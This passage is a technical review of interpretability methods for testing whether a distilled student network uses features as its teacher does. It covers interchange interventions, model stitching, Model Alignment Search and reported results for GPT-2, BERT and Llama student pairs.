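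Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this problem in 2023. According to Grant and colleagues, the three showed that a swap can change the output by combining a part of the layer that doesn't affect behaviour with a dormant part, one that doesn't vary between inputs.

In this example, swapping the neurons one at a time would expose the false result. Swapping $z$ has no effect because the student doesn't use it, and swapping $d$ has no effect because it is 0 in both inputs. But this check can also reject a correct explanation. If a network stores the subject's number in three neurons and uses the majority value, swapping any one of them may have no effect, although the network uses all three. Measuring how much the activations naturally vary along each part of a learned direction helps distinguish the two cases, because each of the three neurons varies with the subject's number on real sentences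 and $d$ never varies.

Swapping individual neurons can create a similar false result without any learned direction. Grant and colleagues describe a network that adds $h_1 - h_2$ to its score, where the two neurons are always equal and so cancel. Swapping only $h_2$ stops the two from cancelling and can flip the decision just as the hypothesis predicts. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

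### Activations outside the normal range

Both false results depend on combinations of activations that the network never produces without intervention. Grant and colleagues show that such combinations are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point gives a point $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that the only convex shapes that contain every point made by such swaps are boxes with sides parallel to the swapped axes.

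They also measured how far altered activations lie from natural ones in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three common methods: adding the average difference between two conditions to the activations, rebuilding the activations from a small number of learned features, and Boundless DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one cloud have to move on average to turn it into another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from one another in a baseline comparison. The paper stresses that this does not make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

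Whether the shift does harm depends on what the experimenter is claiming. If the next layer gives zero weight to the direction of the shift, the shift can't affect that layer's output. But a shift can produce the expected output through a mechanism that natural inputs don't use. Grant and colleagues constructed a layer of three units whose activations add up to a score, with a positive score meaning class A. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and inputs from class B activate none. When they added the average difference in activations between the classes to the activations of a B input, the score became positive, but only because of the third unit, which no natural input activates. When they moved the altered activations back into the range spanned by natural A inputs, the score was no longer positive.

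Some effects of an intervention appear only in certain contexts. In an extension of the same example, the altered activations produced class A when a separate context value was below 0.75 and a third class when it was above 0.75. Without the intervention, context values below 1 never produce that third class. A test that samples only low context values would miss this effect, and no experiment can cover every context.

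The remedy that Grant and colleagues tried is to penalize DAS for producing unnatural activations. For each swap they collect natural inputs that already have the intended combination of values and average their activations to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. The extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \frac12\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \frac12\,\frac{\hat h\cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\lVert\hat h\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{CL}}\rVert}$$

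and they add it to the DAS loss with an adjustable weight. In the 7-billion-parameter model, small weights brought the altered activations closer to the natural ones without reducing accuracy.

Grant and colleagues applied a second version of the loss, which penalizes only the swapped directions, to a small network trained on artificial data with ten classes. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007 with the new loss, while accuracy went from 99.7% to 99.9%. The gain in accuracy was clearer when they learned the rotation on one group of classes and tested it on another. Over these runs, the distance measured in training explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the other group. So the standard test can show almost no difference between two rotations that generalize differently. This evidence comes from a very simple network, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge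 that a smaller shift doesn't guarantee that no hidden pathway is active.

This problem matters when comparing a teacher and a student because the swap may shift activations more in one network than in the other. A low score for the student could mean that it doesn't use the feature, or that the swap produced activations its later layers can't handle. Reporting the size of the shift for both networks helps distinguish these explanations.

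### Maps that do the computing

Maps more flexible than a rotation can find features that no rotation would isolate, but they can also compute the feature themselves. According to Grant and colleagues' summary, Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map can align a network with any causal model.

A layer with two neurons is enough to see how. Let $a$ and $b$ each be $1$ or $-1$, and suppose the later layers output their product, which is $1$ when the two are equal. The layer itself has computed nothing and just holds $a$ and $b$. Now test the false hypothesis that it already contains a variable for whether they are equal. The map

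$$(a, b) \mapsto (ab,\; a)$$

is invertible, because multiplying the two new coordinates gives back $b$. If we take the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base, the inverse map returns

$$(a_{\text{base}},\; a_{\text{base}}\,a_{\text{source}}\,b_{\text{source}})$$

The product of these two values is $a_{\text{source}}b_{\text{source}}$, so the network always gives the predicted answer. The hypothesis scores 100% on both training and test pairs, and every altered state occurs naturally. Neither new data nor a check for unnatural activations would expose the error, because the map itself does the multiplication. If the map is a rotation, no single direction passes this test when swapped.

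Geiger and colleagues are still reluctant to require linear maps, because some networks may store features in ways that no rotation can isolate. For a teacher and student, a reasonable compromise is to start with the same simple family of maps for both and make it more flexible only if it fails on the teacher. If the student then needs a more complex map than the teacher, that is a difference between them.

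### Profiles of components

To build a component profile, the experimenter removes one component at a time, such as an attention head, and measures how much the margin of the correct verb over the wrong one drops. The experimenter does this in both networks and correlates the drops for matched components. The profile gives more detail than accuracy, which can be high in both networks without showing how many components produce the feature's effect in each.

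In this invented example, both networks pass the swap test perfectly. The numbers are the percentage of its margin that each network loses when the experimenter removes the component.

| Component | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 80 |
| B | 28 | 10 |
| C | 25 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 5 |

The correlation between the teacher's and student's losses is 0.51. The teacher relies on three components, whereas the student relies almost entirely on A and would probably fail without it. Feature-level accuracy would not reveal this, because measuring it involves changing the feature and leaving every component in place. Correlation alone doesn't show the size of the losses. A student with losses of 60, 56, 50 and 10 would correlate perfectly with the teacher but be twice as sensitive to every removal, so it is best to report the sizes as well.

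Path patching is a more detailed version of patching that changes the signal one component sends to another and leaves its output to every other component the same. This can show which later component uses the feature. For example, removing head A could reduce the margin equally in two student models, even if A acts directly on the output in one and through a later head in the other.

Matching the teacher's components to the student's requires judgement. GPT-2 has 144 attention heads and DistilGPT-2 has 72, so a one-to-one match leaves half the teacher's heads out of the correlation, even if some of them are important. The experimenter can match heads by their attention patterns, or compare groups of heads that appear to do the same job, but should choose the method before looking at the scores.

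Redundancy is a more serious problem because if two components can each do the whole job, removing either one has no effect and both score zero. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work in which researchers removed an important head and backup heads then contributed more. Removing components in pairs would reveal some of this redundancy, but GPT-2 has 10,296 pairs of heads, and larger groups quickly become too numerous to test exhaustively.

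The scores also depend on what replaces the missing activations. The usual choices are zeros, the average activation, or activations from an input that lacks the relevant information. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted small sets of connections that were enough for subject-verb agreement in the same five Pythia models. These sets kept about 90% of the models' accuracy when activations from altered inputs replaced all the others, but with zeros, accuracy was only 33% to 51% of the sentences. Comparing a teacher and student requires using the same replacement method for both, and a difference that appears with only one method is weak evidence.

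### Many circuits, one mechanism

Some researchers compare whole circuits instead of individual components. An automated method tests connections by removing them one at a time, then restores those whose removal changes the output by more than a set threshold. The connections that remain at the end form the circuit. Little overlap between the teacher's and student's circuits does not necessarily mean that the networks use different mechanisms.

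Bayat Makou and colleagues tested that inference inside single models. On the copying task, they extracted separate circuits for rare and common words, three times for each frequency band. Circuits from different bands looked different, but so did circuits from the same band. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band shared on average only 39% of the connections found in either one. Yet each circuit worked about as well on the test data from another extraction as on its own.

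They then added the connections found in only one frequency band's circuit to a core that all the circuits shared. These connections improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, which suggests they had little special role for that band. Connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' advantage over the core in every model except the smallest.

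The same held for subject-verb agreement, where every sentence contained an attractor. Connections specific to one band helped the other bands 94% to 99% as much as their own. Only one of the five models performed reliably better on the band its circuit came from, by 1.9 percentage points. The researchers did not repeat the interchange interventions for agreement, so the evidence for a single mechanism is weaker there.

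If a teacher's and a student's circuits have an overlap of 0.4, two circuits from the teacher alone might overlap no more than that. Any comparison between teacher and student therefore needs the overlap within the teacher as a baseline.

Some tests can also make a circuit look more complete than it is. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections rejected by the method used to find the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for the shared core on the copying task, its accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Researchers who claim that a student has kept its teacher's circuit should therefore specify which connections their test left intact.

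### Controls

A swap can also change the output just by replacing a large part of the layer. On average, $k$ random directions out of $d$ carry a fraction $k/d$ of the squared difference between the base and source activations. In a layer of 768 neurons, one direction carries 0.13% and 384 directions carry half. The learned directions should therefore do much better than the same number of random directions. This test is easy to pass, because most random directions have little effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 copying circuits with 100 random sets of connections, and every circuit did better, but the random sets didn't have to be connected. A stricter control would use random directions that account for as much variance as the learned ones.

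An untrained network is a better check on the map. The experimenter makes a copy of the student with random weights and trains a new map for it, using the same data and settings. The copy has never learned agreement, so if swaps in the copy also have the predicted effects, the student's score is weak evidence of what the student learned.

DAS can overfit its training swaps, so its results should be tested on new inputs. A rotation of 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters and a single direction has 767, so a few hundred training swaps are few by comparison. The test set should contain nouns, and preferably sentence structures, that did not appear in training. If DAS learned its direction from "the key to the cabinets", testing it on "the label on the bottles" is more informative than testing it on the same nouns in another order.

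A comparison should use the same family of maps and swap the same number of directions in both networks, although one direction is a larger share of a narrow student's layer than of a wide teacher's. Plotting accuracy against the number of directions avoids relying on a single choice of that number. If the teacher reaches 95% accuracy with one direction and the student needs 40 directions to match it, a table of only their best scores would hide the difference.

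These controls guard against seeing a feature's effect where there is none. To check that their method could also detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, depending on the prompt's first word. In six networks, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components. The circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated extractions of the same rule's circuit, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. For agreement, a similar control would be a student trained to follow the nearest noun. If the test gives that student the same score as the teacher, it can't establish that any other student uses the subject's number.

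## Can activity be exchanged between teacher and student?

In the interchange interventions described so far, the base and source activations come from the same network. Researchers also move activations from one network into another and check whether the second can use them. A student's later layers may run well on the teacher's activations, and the teacher's on the student's, even if the two networks don't use the same features in the same way. The networks store their features in different neurons, so researchers have to translate the activations between them, and the translation itself can create the apparent match.

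### Model stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015. It connects the first layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trainable map, and the weights of both networks stay frozen. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the best loss that such a combination can reach as

$$\mathcal{L}_\ell(r;A) = \inf_{s\in\mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}\left(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r\right)$$

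Here $r$ computes the borrowed activations, $s$ is the map, $\mathcal{S}$ is the family of allowed maps, and $A_{>\ell}$ is the part of the receiving network after layer $\ell$. The stitching penalty is $\mathcal{L}_\ell(r;A)-\mathcal{L}(A)$, the extra loss compared with the receiving network on its own. The experimenter trains the map on the task's training data and measures the penalty on test data. A penalty of zero or less means the later layers do at least as well with the borrowed activations as with the network's own.

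Stitching needs a map, but the map has to be simple. Without one, stitching would fail even between networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. If the experimenter retrained all the later layers instead, the combination could do well with almost any first half, including an untrained one. Bansal and colleagues chose linear maps that treat every image position or token alike. As a check, they stitched an untrained network into a trained one. The penalty was high at later layers but low at the first few, so a low penalty near the input is weak evidence about what the networks have learned.

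Stitching often gave a different verdict from CKA:

| Image classifiers compared | CKA | Stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels, and trained mostly without them | 0.35 to 0.9, depending on the layer | Penalty of at most 3% |
| Trained on 5,000 and on 25,000 images | As low as 0 | Layers trained on more images improve the other network |
| Narrow, and eight times as wide | 0.7 to 0.9 | Wider layers improve a narrower network, but not the reverse |

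Bansal and colleagues attribute the first row to differences in directions that don't matter for the classification. A stitching map can ignore these directions, as well as the noisy extra neurons that lower CKA. Unlike a symmetric score such as CKA, stitching also shows which of two representations is more useful, which helps when comparing a wide teacher with a narrow student.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the family of measures to which CKA belongs, to derive an upper bound on the error after stitching. Stitching should therefore work when alignment is high. The bound also allows a small error when alignment is low, such as a penalty of 3% at a CKA of 0.35.

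### What the map can hide

A low penalty is poor evidence of shared causal use, as the teacher and student with an identical two-neuron layer show. The teacher reads $z$ (the subject's number), and the student reads $c$ (the nearest noun's). When the student's layer is stitched into the teacher, the map can leave the activations unchanged. The teacher's later layers read $z$ and always choose the right verb, although the student itself never uses $z$. When the teacher's layer is stitched into the student, the map swaps the two neurons, so the student's later layers receive $z$ in place of $c$. This combination is also always right, while the student alone gets 5% of ordinary sentences wrong, so the penalty is −5 percentage points. Both layers therefore score as excellent substitutes for each other, and the scores don't reveal that the student uses the nearest noun instead of the subject.

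Some versions train the map to reproduce the source network's outputs instead of the correct answers. This doesn't help here, because the map from student to teacher then puts $c$ where the teacher uses $z$, and the teacher reproduces the student's mistakes exactly.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, identifies three weaknesses behind results like these. First, a stitching map runs in only one direction. Training a second map for the other direction doesn't guarantee that the two are consistent, and in the example above a state sent from student to teacher and back returns with its neurons swapped. Second, the map can use activity that has no effect in the source network, as it does with the student's $z$. Third, stitching replaces the whole layer, so the map needs to produce only one adequate state for each output. Two states, one for singular and one for plural, would be enough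 to get every verb right, whereas the layer naturally has four.

### Stitching networks that have little in common

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) compared 16 small image classifiers trained on the same task, each with 10 to 18 layers. They stitched every block of each network into every block of all 16 networks, including itself. A late layer could usually feed any layer at an earlier relative depth in the receiving network and still give high accuracy. The researchers had expected a layer to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours.

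One explanation for a successful stitch is that a late layer already contains the image's class, and the map only has to pass it to the receiving network. The other, which Hernandez and colleagues call the hacking hypothesis, is that the map creates activations unlike any the receiving network normally produces, but that still lead to the right answer. Under either explanation, a successful stitch doesn't show which of a teacher's twelve layers corresponds to a given layer of a six-layer student.

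Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to classify patches of plain colour and another to classify grey handwritten digits. They then stitched the first to the second by training a map between them on the colour patches, so that each colour produced one of the ten digit labels. The stitched network was 100% accurate wherever they joined the two, while the digit network alone was 99.0% accurate on digits. The stitched network's input contained no digits, so the map can't have passed on any information about shape.

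They then removed the source network and instead generated a random vector for each class, made noisy copies of it, and stitched the copies into a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy was below 5% when the copies were inserted before the first or second block, 96.6% before the third, and 100% at every later point, compared with 76.1% for the classifier on real photographs. A network trained on photographs could also be stitched successfully into one trained to recognize birds from recordings of their songs, but only at the last layer. There the stitched network classified the photographs with 88.4% accuracy, while the birdsong network scored 78.0% on its own task.

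Smith and colleagues think stitching worked because the source activations formed well-separated clusters, which the map could match to the receiving network's classes one by one. When they scattered the random vectors more widely, accuracy fell.

These maps were trained on a task the receiving network had never learned, which is not how Bansal and colleagues used stitching and could be grounds for objecting to the result. Smith and colleagues also ran a test closer to the original procedure, on digits whose background colour always matched their class. At every layer, a network that classified by colour could be stitched into one that classified by shape, and the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone. Testing on these digits is like testing the nearest-noun student on sentences without attractors.

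Failed stitches are also hard to interpret, because training may not have found a good map. When Smith and colleagues stitched a network to itself, its accuracy rose, so even a simple map does some processing of its own.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the misleading successes to standard stitching's failure to account for the networks' invariances, meaning the input changes that each network ignores. It argues that training the map only on the final output is too lenient, while training it to copy the receiving layer's activations is too strict, because this also penalizes differences that later layers ignore. It proposes training the map so that the receiving network's activations, from the stitch to the layer before the output, resemble its normal ones, which should discourage hacking. In the agreement example, however, the unchanged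 map from student to teacher already gives the teacher exactly its normal activations, so this training objective alone would not reveal that the student ignores $z$.

### Model Alignment Search

Grant's method, Model Alignment Search (MAS), combines stitching with distributed alignment search. It exchanges only part of each layer's activity, and the exchange must work within each network as well as between them.

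1. Choose a layer in each network and a variable to exchange, such as the subject's number.
2. Give each network its own rotation, and reserve the same $k$ rotated coordinates in both for the variable.
3. Run one network on a base input and either network on a source input. Replace the base's $k$ coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and let the receiving network continue.
4. Train both rotations together on all four kinds of swap: teacher to teacher, student to student, teacher to student and student to teacher.
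5. Measure on new swaps how often the output matches the counterfactual behaviour, meaning the output expected if only that variable had changed.

A swap from teacher to student is

$$\hat h_s = R_s^{-1}\left[(I-D)\,R_s\,h_s^{\text{base}} + D\,R_t\,h_t^{\text{source}}\right]$$

where $D$ selects the $k$ shared coordinates. This is the earlier formula for a swap within one network, except that the source activations come from the teacher and pass through the teacher's rotation. Grant also lets each rotation include a single scaling factor.

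The result is interchange intervention accuracy. When comparing methods, Grant reports the worst direction for MAS. The table shows why this matters when the shared coordinate is $z$ in the teacher and $c$ in the student, and we pair sentences at random.

| Swap | Subject's number, ordinary text | Subject's number, balanced sentences | Source network's own verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher to teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% |
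| Teacher to student | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Student to teacher | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| Student to student | 95% | 50% | 100% |

The scores in the first two columns of results measure whether the verb agrees with the source sentence's subject after each swap. Moving activity only from teacher to student would make the networks look identical. Swaps in the other directions show the difference, clearly on balanced sentences and faintly on ordinary text. No other single direction in the student's activity restores the match, because none passes the within-student test on balanced sentences.

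The last column instead takes the source network's own choice of verb as the correct output, and by this standard all four directions succeed. Both networks have an internal variable that sets the verb's number, and these variables are interchangeable, but the networks compute them from different nouns. MAS therefore tests for shared use of the subject's number only if the subject's number determines the expected output.

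### Networks that count

Most of Grant's experiments used small networks trained to count. In the main task, a network receives between 1 and 20 object tokens of three kinds, followed by a trigger. It must then produce one response token for each object, and an end token. If we replace a count of 3 with a count of 7 from another sequence, the network should behave as if it had received 7 objects.

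Grant trained two copies of each network from different random seeds to above 99.99% accuracy. The networks included two-layer transformers and two recurrent types, GRUs and LSTMs, which carry a summary of the sequence from one token to the next. Grant trained each pair of rotations on 10,000 swaps.

Two GRUs that differed only in their seed could successfully exchange both hidden states and embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network. Representational similarity analysis gave the embeddings a low score because it compared the two similarity tables by rank. When Grant used an ordinary correlation on the same tables, the score rose almost to its maximum. The example is therefore stronger evidence about rank correlation than about similarity scores in general.

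Pairs of transformers showed the opposite pattern. Swapping the hidden state at one position transferred the count poorly, while CKA and representational similarity analysis gave higher scores. Grant suggests the scores may overstate the similarity, because earlier work had found that transformers recompute the count at every step from the preceding tokens instead of carrying it forward. But Grant also says one might expect higher CKA scores from two copies of the same architecture. Two transformers that both recount at every step may work in the same way even though the swaps fail, because a state that doesn't carry the count can't transfer it, even to another sequence in the same network. For such cases, MAS has a stepwise version that swaps the states at every position from the start of the sequence up to a chosen point.

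Comparisons between recurrent networks and transformers gave very high accuracy, but only for embeddings, where every pairing of GRUs, LSTMs and transformers scored above 0.99. A GRU trained on a version of the task using the same token for objects and responses scored only 0.555 against the original GRUs. Embeddings identify the current token and contain no running count, so these results don't show that a GRU and a transformer count in the same way.

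Grant also compared GRUs trained to give the number of objects modulo 4 with GRUs trained to round it to the nearest multiple of 3. Swapping a single count variable worked within each group, but less well between groups. In an arithmetic task, the number of remaining operations was interchangeable with the main task's count, but the running total was less interchangeable. This gap narrowed but did not close when Grant restricted the totals to between 1 and 10, the same range as the remaining operations. So networks can each have a number that controls their output without storing it in a compatible form.

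MAS was also harder to satisfy than stitching. For two GRUs on the main task, MAS preserved the behaviour with swaps of as few as four dimensions, whereas stitching was almost perfect with a rank-2 map, which can pass on only two. This fits the argument that stitching needs only a few adequate states. MAS can still give false positives, though, and Grant acknowledges that it can't guarantee the removal of activity unrelated to the variable.

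### Toxic and non-toxic language models

The experiment closest to a practical audit used the language model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Grant fine-tuned copies of it on either toxic or non-toxic text from three datasets. The copies then continued 32-token openings for 64 tokens. Each swap replaced the states at every position up to a randomly chosen point, and Grant trained the rotations to make the receiving model produce the words that the source model had written.

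Swapping activity worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic model and a non-toxic one. Grant proposes diagnosing a new model by comparing it with known toxic and non-toxic models. But the experiment doesn't isolate a toxicity variable. It scores the swaps against the source model's own words, as in the last column of the table above, so two models could match because they write similar text, even if the causes differ. Comparing their outputs might separate the groups just as well.

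None of these experiments compares a student with its teacher. The counting networks learned independently from the same kind of data. The language model is a distilled student, as its name indicates, but Grant compared fine-tuned copies of it only with one another.

### Adapting the exchange to a smaller student

A difference in width is the easiest obstacle to remove. Instead of a full rotation, each network can have a matrix with $k$ perpendicular columns of length 1, $Q_t$ for the teacher and $Q_s$ for the student. Grant gives a version of the swap that uses only these:

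$$\hat h_s = h_s^{\text{base}} + Q_s\left(Q_t^{\top}h_t^{\text{source}} - Q_s^{\top}h_s^{\text{base}}\right)$$

The length of each column in $Q_t$ equals the width of the teacher's layer, and the length of each column in $Q_s$ equals the width of the student's. Only $k$ has to be the same for both, and it can't exceed the student's width. Grant used this version to compare the embeddings of a counting GRU with those of an 8-billion-parameter language model that counted from examples in its prompt. The accuracy was 0.400, so matching the dimensions doesn't ensure a successful exchange.

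When the teacher and student differ in depth, an exchange requires a search over pairs of layers, and each pair needs its own training in four directions. There is little point in exchanging activity at a layer of either network that fails the within-network test.

A student that started as a partial copy of its teacher allows a simpler first test. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes a method for models fine-tuned from the same base to prefer harmful answers. It transplants the outputs of selected attention heads from one model into another without a trained map and, as a control, does the same with random sets that have as many heads in each layer. A similar transplant is possible between GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, which has the same width and started with copies of half of GPT-2's layers. Because no map is trained, a success couldn't be due to one, but a failure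 would be less informative, since distillation may have moved the same feature to a different direction.

The counting networks were almost perfect, but students also make mistakes that their teachers don't. If the student chooses the right verb in 90% of sentences, a swap that works as intended may still give the wrong verb. The accuracy of swaps between teacher and student should therefore be compared with the accuracy of swaps within each network. A network of the student's size, trained on the same text without a teacher, would show how much of the match is due to distillation.

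Even with these precautions, the exchange can fail between a teacher and student that make the same causal use of a feature. Each network might respond correctly when an experimenter changes the subject's number using that network's own activations, but not when the activations come from the other network, because the two encode number differently. An engineer who wants to edit or monitor the feature in such a student can't simply translate the teacher's direction and has to find the student's own.

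## What has been found in real teacher and student pairs?

Researchers have used both similarity scores and interventions to compare only a few teachers with their own students. Those students learned mainly from their teachers' outputs. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) proposes training the internal components to match as well, which might give different results.

### Two tasks, one pair of networks

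Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 using CKA. The scores averaged 0.921 when they paired layers by relative depth and 0.752 when they paired layers by number. They also tested both networks on two tasks for which other researchers had already worked out GPT-2's circuits.

One task is to identify an indirect object. After "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a book to", the next word should be "Anna". In GPT-2, some attention heads detect that Tom's name appears twice, others steer attention away from it, and "name-mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 attend to the remaining name and copy it to the end of the text. GPT-2 ranked the correct name above the other on 94.8% of the prompts, and its student, DistilGPT-2, did so on 35.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the student was systematically wrong. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may favour the name that appears more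 often, but they did not test this.

The other task is to complete a range of years. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two-digit number above 32 is a valid ending. GPT-2 was right on 94.0% of these prompts and DistilGPT-2 on 87.3%. The average total probability of the valid endings was 0.855 for GPT-2 and 0.750 for DistilGPT-2. A layer-4 head in DistilGPT-2 resembles GPT-2's year-comparing head, and the attention patterns of the two heads had a mean correlation of 0.945.

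Both results come from the same two networks, and so from the same CKA scores. The student lost one ability and kept most of the other, so an engineer could not have predicted from the mean CKA of 0.921 alone which one it would keep.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also compared individual features using sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In the middle and late layers, a feature's activity in the student had an average correlation of about 0.53 with its activity in the teacher and was only about half as strong. CKA in the middle layers was higher, at 0.967. Part of this gap may come from the method, because they computed CKA on averages over whole texts and the feature correlations on single tokens. They also used existing autoencoders built for GPT-2, which would miss any features that only the student has.

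### What the two tasks leave open

The indirect-object result is weaker evidence against CKA than it first appears. The CKA scores describe averages over whole stories, but the name-mover heads act at the last position of a prompt with two names. Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not measure CKA at that position on those prompts, where it might have been low enough to reveal the loss.

The student also fails the task, so an auditor could have found the problem by checking its answers, without looking inside the network. A student that computes the right answers differently from the teacher is harder to audit.

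It is also unclear how much of the indirect-object circuit remains in the student. Faumi and Sumanathilaka looked for a student counterpart to each of five name-mover heads in the teacher, and the best matches had a CKA of 0.18 to 0.52 between attention patterns. Four of the matched heads had none of the original head's preference for the correct name, and the measure of this preference was undefined for the fifth. But the search covered only the 20 student components with the largest direct contributions to the correct answer. The largest contribution was 0.0168, compared with 2.74 in the teacher, so the selection may have been close to arbitrary. Haskins and Adams matched one of the same teacher heads to a student head in layer 5, whereas Faumi and Sumanathilaka matched it to one in layer 0.

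Another problem is that teacher and student layers with the same number may not correspond. To test what was left of the circuit, Faumi and Sumanathilaka patched the seven student heads whose layer and head numbers match those of heads in GPT-2's circuit. One was head 11 in layer 4, which in GPT-2 attends to the previous word. Haskins and Adams found a head with an almost identical attention pattern in the student, but it was head 11 in layer 2. This fits the student's initialization, which copied every other teacher layer. So Faumi and Sumanathilaka probably patched the wrong head, and the small effects they found are weak evidence that the early part of the circuit has stopped working.

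Experiments only partly verify that the year task survives in the student. In runs on altered prompts, restoring the normal activations of two early heads raised the probability of a valid ending by 0.283 and 0.255 in the student and by 0.332 and 0.305 in the teacher. This shows that the starting year affects the student's answer. But Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not intervene on the layer-4 head itself or use path patching to trace the signal from the early heads to the output, and they acknowledge that the full causal chain remains untested.

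They describe the teacher's comparison head as having been "remapped" into layer 4 of the student, but the head may have been there before distillation began. It is head 1 in both networks, and their list of paired layers matches the student's layer 4 with the teacher's layer 9. If the student's layer 4 began as a copy of the teacher's layer 9, distillation only had to preserve the head.

### Heavier reliance on single heads

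Haskins and Adams found the same pair of heads in a different task, which was to continue a sequence of numbers scattered among other words. They removed components from each network by replacing their activations with averages from scrambled sequences, and kept those whose removal cut the margin of the correct number over a wrong one by at least 20%. With everything else removed, these components preserved about 80% of the margin in both networks. The table shows how removing the most important heads changed the margin.

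| What the head does | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Encodes the numbers in the sequence | −33.18% | −87.73% |
| Moves them to the end of the text | −41.64% | −72.83% |
| Helps produce the next number | −34.94% | −77.57% |
| Detects repeated elements | −27.83% | No counterpart found |

They also ran both networks on scrambled sequences and restored the activations from the correct sequence one place at a time. Restoring the activations that encode the numbers multiplied the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 1.51 in the teacher and 1.63 in the student. Most of this effect came from the heads in the first row of the table, along with a probable backup head in the teacher. This is some of the best evidence that a distilled student uses a feature as its teacher does, because restoring the same information had a similar effect in both networks. The evidence would be stronger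 if they had also replaced one number with another and checked that the answer changed to the predicted number.

Even closely matched heads differed in what they contributed. Haskins and Adams checked which words the successor head (the third in the table) promoted most strongly. The teacher's head had the next number among its top five words in 87% of cases, and the student's did in 97%. The teacher's head also had the number just given in its top five in 59% of cases, compared with only 4% for the student's, so the student's head is more specialized. Removing one of the teacher's MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that process each word position separately, slightly improved the teacher's answers. The student seems to have no equivalent block.

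Haskins and Adams repeated parts of the study with BERT and its student DistilBERT, and with Llama-3.1-8B and its 4-billion-parameter student Minitron. Each student has half as many layers as its teacher. They removed each component separately, and the table gives the average drop in the margin.

| Pair | Teacher | Student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 3.06% | 12.24% | 4.0 |
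| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.26% | 16.89% | 2.7 |
| Llama and Minitron | 0.84% | 2.20% | 2.6 |

We would expect some of this difference from halving the number of components. If every component contributed equally to the margin, each share would double. The ratios are all above 2, which suggests that the students also have less redundancy. But the study did not include small networks trained without a teacher, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from distillation and how much from having fewer layers.

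The BERT pair is the clearest example of similar activations with different causal importance. The last MLP blocks of BERT and DistilBERT had a cosine similarity of 0.928, higher than that of another pair of blocks that both networks relied on heavily. But removing the last block cut the margin by 76.68% in the teacher and only 4.98% in the student. Both networks were weak at this task, so the margins were small and the percentages may be noisy. The comparison used cosine similarity rather than CKA, but CKA would also miss this kind of difference.

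### A score that includes influence

Haskins and Adams tried to fix this problem with a score that combines the similarity of components with their effect on the task. They remove each component $c$ from model $m$ and measure the drop in the margin, counting any improvement as zero. Dividing by the largest drop in that model gives an influence $I_m(c)$ between 0 and 1. They then match each teacher component to the most similar student component of the same type and compute

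$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(c_T,\,c_S)\in M} S(c_T,c_S)\,\bigl(1-|I_T(c_T)-I_S(c_S)|\bigr)$$

where $M$ is the set of matched pairs and $S$ is their similarity. A pair gets full credit only if the two components have similar activations and the same relative influence. When Haskins and Adams added more and more random noise to the student's activations, the score fell to about 0.2, so it does detect severe damage.

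The score can still be high when the student can't do the task. Haskins and Adams report the average of the teacher's and student's margins, and the gap between them. On indirect objects, the average was 1.3129 and the gap was 3.6974, so the student's margin was $1.3129 - 3.6974/2$, or about −0.54. A negative margin means the student ranked the wrong name above the right one. The score for this task was 0.918. The same calculation gives the other margins in the table.

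| Pair and task | Score | Teacher's margin | Student's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, number sequences in digits | 0.945 | 6.12 | 3.92 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, number sequences in words | 0.940 | 3.85 | −1.68 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, indirect objects | 0.918 | 3.16 | −0.54 |
| BERT and DistilBERT, indirect objects | 0.880 | 3.15 | 1.35 |

On number words, the student's margin was −1.68, which means it gave the wrong word about five times the probability of the correct one. Yet the score was almost the same as for digits, where the student did well. On indirect objects, DistilBERT usually gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, but it scored lower than DistilGPT-2, which usually did the opposite.

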